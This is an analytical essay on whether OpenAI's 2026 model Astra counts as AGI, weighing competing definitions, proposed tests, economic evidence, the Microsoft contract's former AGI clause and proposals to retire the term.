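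Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to support that judgement. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to say that Brockman and Huang had not established their claim, but it also prevents anyone from establishing that the claim is false.

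Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 Is Already So Strong, Why Do We Still Refuse to Call It AGI?", 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the disagreement, arguing that the dispute would have disappeared if a machine had really crossed the threshold. But people who use different definitions can go on disagreeing however good the machine is. Someone who thinks AGI requires a body, for example, won't accept any machine without one, even if others do.

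Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so lenders can charge more. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. According to Roytburg, real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases.

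This is useful evidence about the expectations of investors, who have money at stake. It applies best to definitions of AGI that refer to economic work. A machine could be as intelligent as a person without raising economic growth, for instance if it cost too much to run or if regulators kept it out of hospitals and courts.

### The tests researchers had proposed

A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had suggested. The society found no generally accepted test. Its list includes Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, which a model without a body can't attempt because it requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

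The society reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Astra's results are uneven, and they don't show how it compares with people.

Nobody had tried Astra on some of the tests. In the rows for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the society could enter only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. (A machine passes the Lovelace test if it produces something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it.) An earlier model's success is a reason to expect a later one to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee it. For example, training a new model to be less chatty might make it worse at passing for a person.

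The list also includes ten tasks from a bet that Marcus mentioned in his reply to Huang. The bet is about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus made it at odds of ten to one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who expects rapid progress in AI, soon after Brundage left OpenAI in 2024. They regard success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence that AI is general in the sense meant by "AGI".

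One task is to watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh. Another is to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are encouraging, although those games are much smaller than commercial ones. A third task is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The AGI Society reports that Astra formalised and verified a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is impressive, but the task requires a machine to translate proofs in general.

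Three of the ten tasks require work worthy of an Oscar, a Pulitzer Prize or a Nobel Prize. The rule allows only two failures, so a machine must complete at least one of these to pass, which hardly any human could do. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but most well-educated adults can't write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which refers to a well-educated adult, but then used a list that Forrester thinks partly describes superintelligence. The complaint that the list is too difficult is fair, but the complaint about moving the goalposts is weaker because the bet is older than the definition. Marcus could also have rejected Huang's claim using the easier definition, since nobody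 has shown that Astra meets it either.

### General, but not very good

If AGI requires only breadth, it may have arrived long before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

They treat generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, by contrast, could attempt almost any request in words but did many of them badly. Agüera y Arcas thinks that people now confuse AGI with superintelligence because they don't distinguish between the two dimensions.

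Agüera y Arcas attributes this breadth to how language models are trained. Developers train them on a single task, predicting the next word, but doing that well requires knowing a lot about the world. To predict the last word of a detective story, for example, a model may have to work out who committed the murder. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

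An obvious objection is that people with aphasia can lose language and still do arithmetic or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts that language and reasoning are separate in people but says the two are not cleanly separated in language models. His reply is reasonable because his claim is about how these machines became general, not how people did. The reply also implies that fluent conversation could be better evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

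Separating generality from level of performance makes many disputes clearer, but a definition of generality can't ignore level completely. A program that typed random letters would respond to every request, and nobody would call it general. To count the tasks a machine can do, someone has to decide how well it must do each one. The models of 2023 were very general if a barely recognisable attempt was enough, but much narrower if the work had to be acceptable to a customer. Morris and colleagues' scale sets the minimum at the performance of an unskilled person, which is why they could call ChatGPT an "Emerging" AGI in 2023.

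Two researchers who helped establish the field of AGI told Musser that today's machines still fall short of it. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being and learn better from less reading. This standard excludes people by definition, so it can't be a test of human-level intelligence, though Bach may be right that engineers should aim for it.

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. This is an odd objection to AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would match a very capable person. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more serious. Someone could test it by asking both for new research ideas and having experts judge the ideas without knowing who produced them.

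### One model under five definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones compared definitions of AGI by applying each to the same claim, that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim passed only when AGI meant performance on tasks. It failed when AGI meant a full psychological profile or efficient learning, and the result was unclear when AGI meant economic work, because nobody had shown that the systems could replace workers.

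The table below applies five definitions to Astra.

| What AGI requires | Evidence from Astra | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Met 65 per cent of the requirements in Epoch AI's office tasks | A test that covers most kinds of paid work | Not shown, and unlikely |
| Matching the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Excellent results in mathematics and unfamiliar games | Skilled adults' scores on the same wide range of tasks | Undecided |
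| Full marks for each of ten human abilities | No published score | Results for all ten, especially long-term memory | Not shown |
| Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Used fewer moves than the median successful player in small games | Tests of learning in other settings, such as a new job | Not shown |
| A broad range of abilities, even at a low level | Handles a wide variety of requests, as earlier models did | An agreed minimum level and number of tasks | Yes, on any modest minimum |

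Astra most clearly meets the easiest definition, but models had already met that one in 2023, so Huang can't use it to say that AGI arrived with Astra. He might be right under the second definition, because Astra could already be better than the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. Researchers would have to test many skilled adults to find out.

The missing evidence about memory matters because definitions of AGI treat memory differently. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman answered that whether memories are stored in the network or in notes the model writes for itself is a detail, as long as the system learns from people and adapts to their needs. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a similar workaround, rereading a long record, as a contortion that hides a missing ability.

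Brockman is right if the notes do everything memory does. A receptionist who writes down each patient's preferences and always checks them may serve patients as well as one who remembers. But she has to decide what to write down before she knows what will matter. If a patient mentions a holiday in passing and later asks for an appointment "after I'm back", a receptionist who remembers the conversation has an advantage. A trial lasting several weeks would show how often a machine that relies on notes needs a detail it didn't write down.

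### Adding up results from different machines

Astra only verified the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The AGI Society reports that a more capable internal OpenAI model found it. Astra's own mathematical research was more modest. According to Fried, Astra helped improve a result about gaps between prime numbers.

People often list what "AI can do" as if one machine did it all. Magnus Carlsen can beat nearly everyone at chess, and Stephen Wiltshire can draw a city from memory. Humans can therefore do both, but it doesn't follow that any one person can. Similarly, when a list combines the best results from many AI models, there may be no single model that can achieve all of them.

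Counting a task as done if any model has done it can greatly overstate what a single model can do. Suppose three models each succeed at 60 per cent of tasks, and their successes are independent. The combined count would include 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, of the tasks, although no model does more than 60 per cent. Real models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, so the difference would usually be smaller.

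The same mistake can lead people to underrate a machine. Halperin tested AI by asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Roytburg reports this in an article about Astra, but the result is evidence about GPT-5.6, and Astra might have done better.

A company could reply that it can connect several models and sell them as one product. That is legitimate, since we consider people intelligent even though different parts of their brains do different things. But the product has to choose the right model for each task. In the example above, perfect choices would give a success rate of 94 per cent, while random choices would give 60 per cent. The company should therefore test the whole product rather than add up the scores of its parts.

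The same model can score very differently at different settings. With the standard interface, Astra scored 17.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize set it to low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. Anyone making a claim about Astra should therefore specify the settings and whether customers can afford them.

OpenAI's leaders did not all have the same system in mind either. Huxiu cites an interview from about a week before the launch in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was not quite at AGI. He expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said at about the same time that the company was 80 per cent of the way there. Altman's forecast could come true even if Brockman was wrong about Astra.

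### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, Microsoft would have immediately lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, and received a share of revenue and a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI insisted on the AGI condition to stop one company from owning something so important, but the contract did not clearly define AGI.

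In 2023 the companies reportedly added a second test, that the system be capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. This made the contract clearer, because profit is much easier to measure than intelligence. But profit is a bad measure of how general a machine is. A narrow program that predicted share prices slightly better than its rivals might earn $100 billion, while a brilliant machine would earn nothing if its makers gave it away. The result would also depend on competition. If two companies built equally capable machines and cut their prices to compete, both machines might fail a test that either would have passed without a rival.

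The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The expert panel the companies introduced in October 2025 reduced this problem because OpenAI could no longer decide alone. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition and procedure had not changed.

Two months later, according to Huxiu, they removed the AGI triggers altogether. Microsoft's licence now lasts until 2032 and the revenue share until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. Brockman said in September that AGI no longer had a contractual role, which fits this account.

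Fixed dates are easy to apply, and they let the companies avoid an argument about the meaning of AGI by making its arrival irrelevant to the contract. But they don't serve the original purpose. If OpenAI builds an extraordinarily powerful system in 2028, Microsoft will keep its licence for about four more years, whereas by 2033 the licence will already have ended.

The change also makes Brockman's announcement weaker evidence of AGI than a formal declaration before April 2026 would have been. Such a declaration would have started a procedure with large financial consequences, so OpenAI would have needed to be fairly confident before making one. In September, the company could welcome everyone to the AGI era without affecting Microsoft's rights. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the order of events, which is sensible, since companies rewrite contracts for many reasons.

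### Whether to keep the word

Information Age reports that Altman himself has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed that researchers stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They argue that the shared term creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who are pursuing different things, and that its vagueness makes for bad science because imprecise claims are hard to refute. Researchers who promise a general tool can also put off deciding what it is for, a problem the paper calls "generality debt".

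They recommend choosing several specific goals, supporting different approaches, and including more disciplines and communities in the choice. OpenAI's safety rules illustrate why specific thresholds can be more useful than the term AGI. Fried reports that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the most powerful cyber features to a small group of trusted testers, while Brockman's talk of AGI had no such effect.

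Specific thresholds also have a disadvantage, because they cover only the abilities that someone thought of in advance. A machine might stay just below every threshold and still transform an economy by being fairly good at thousands of ordinary jobs. Governments need a way to discuss that possibility, and a word for breadth helps. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' proposal would still let researchers measure breadth, but they would have to say which kind they meant.

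Aguilera Briones would keep the competing definitions and audit the people behind them. The audit covers who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who decides whether a machine meets it, whether outsiders can check that decision, and who may change the rules. It is meant for institutions such as governments, which often have to use definitions written by companies or researchers in other countries.

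Huang's claim does badly in such an audit. He gave no definition, his company profits from AI, and nobody else certified the result. ARC Prize does better because it publishes its definition, tests other organisations' models and reports the conditions. But it designs the test and decides when to replace it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worry that such benchmarks encourage companies to chase high scores.

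An audit can show that a definition suits the person who proposed it, but not whether the definition is sound. A chipmaker, for example, could propose an excellent test. The method also needs testing, since Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them without a second assessor. If several assessors applied it separately and reached similar results, a government would have more reason to rely on it.

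The least disruptive option is to keep "AGI" as a rough term, like "spring". Gardeners can plan for spring even though they disagree about the day it begins, and researchers can say that machines are becoming more general without agreeing on when they become AGI. A rough term is good enough for describing a trend or choosing what to study next, but it is too vague for a contract under which one company loses its rights when AGI arrives. A law or contract would have to name the abilities that matter and a way to test them, which would make the term unnecessary.
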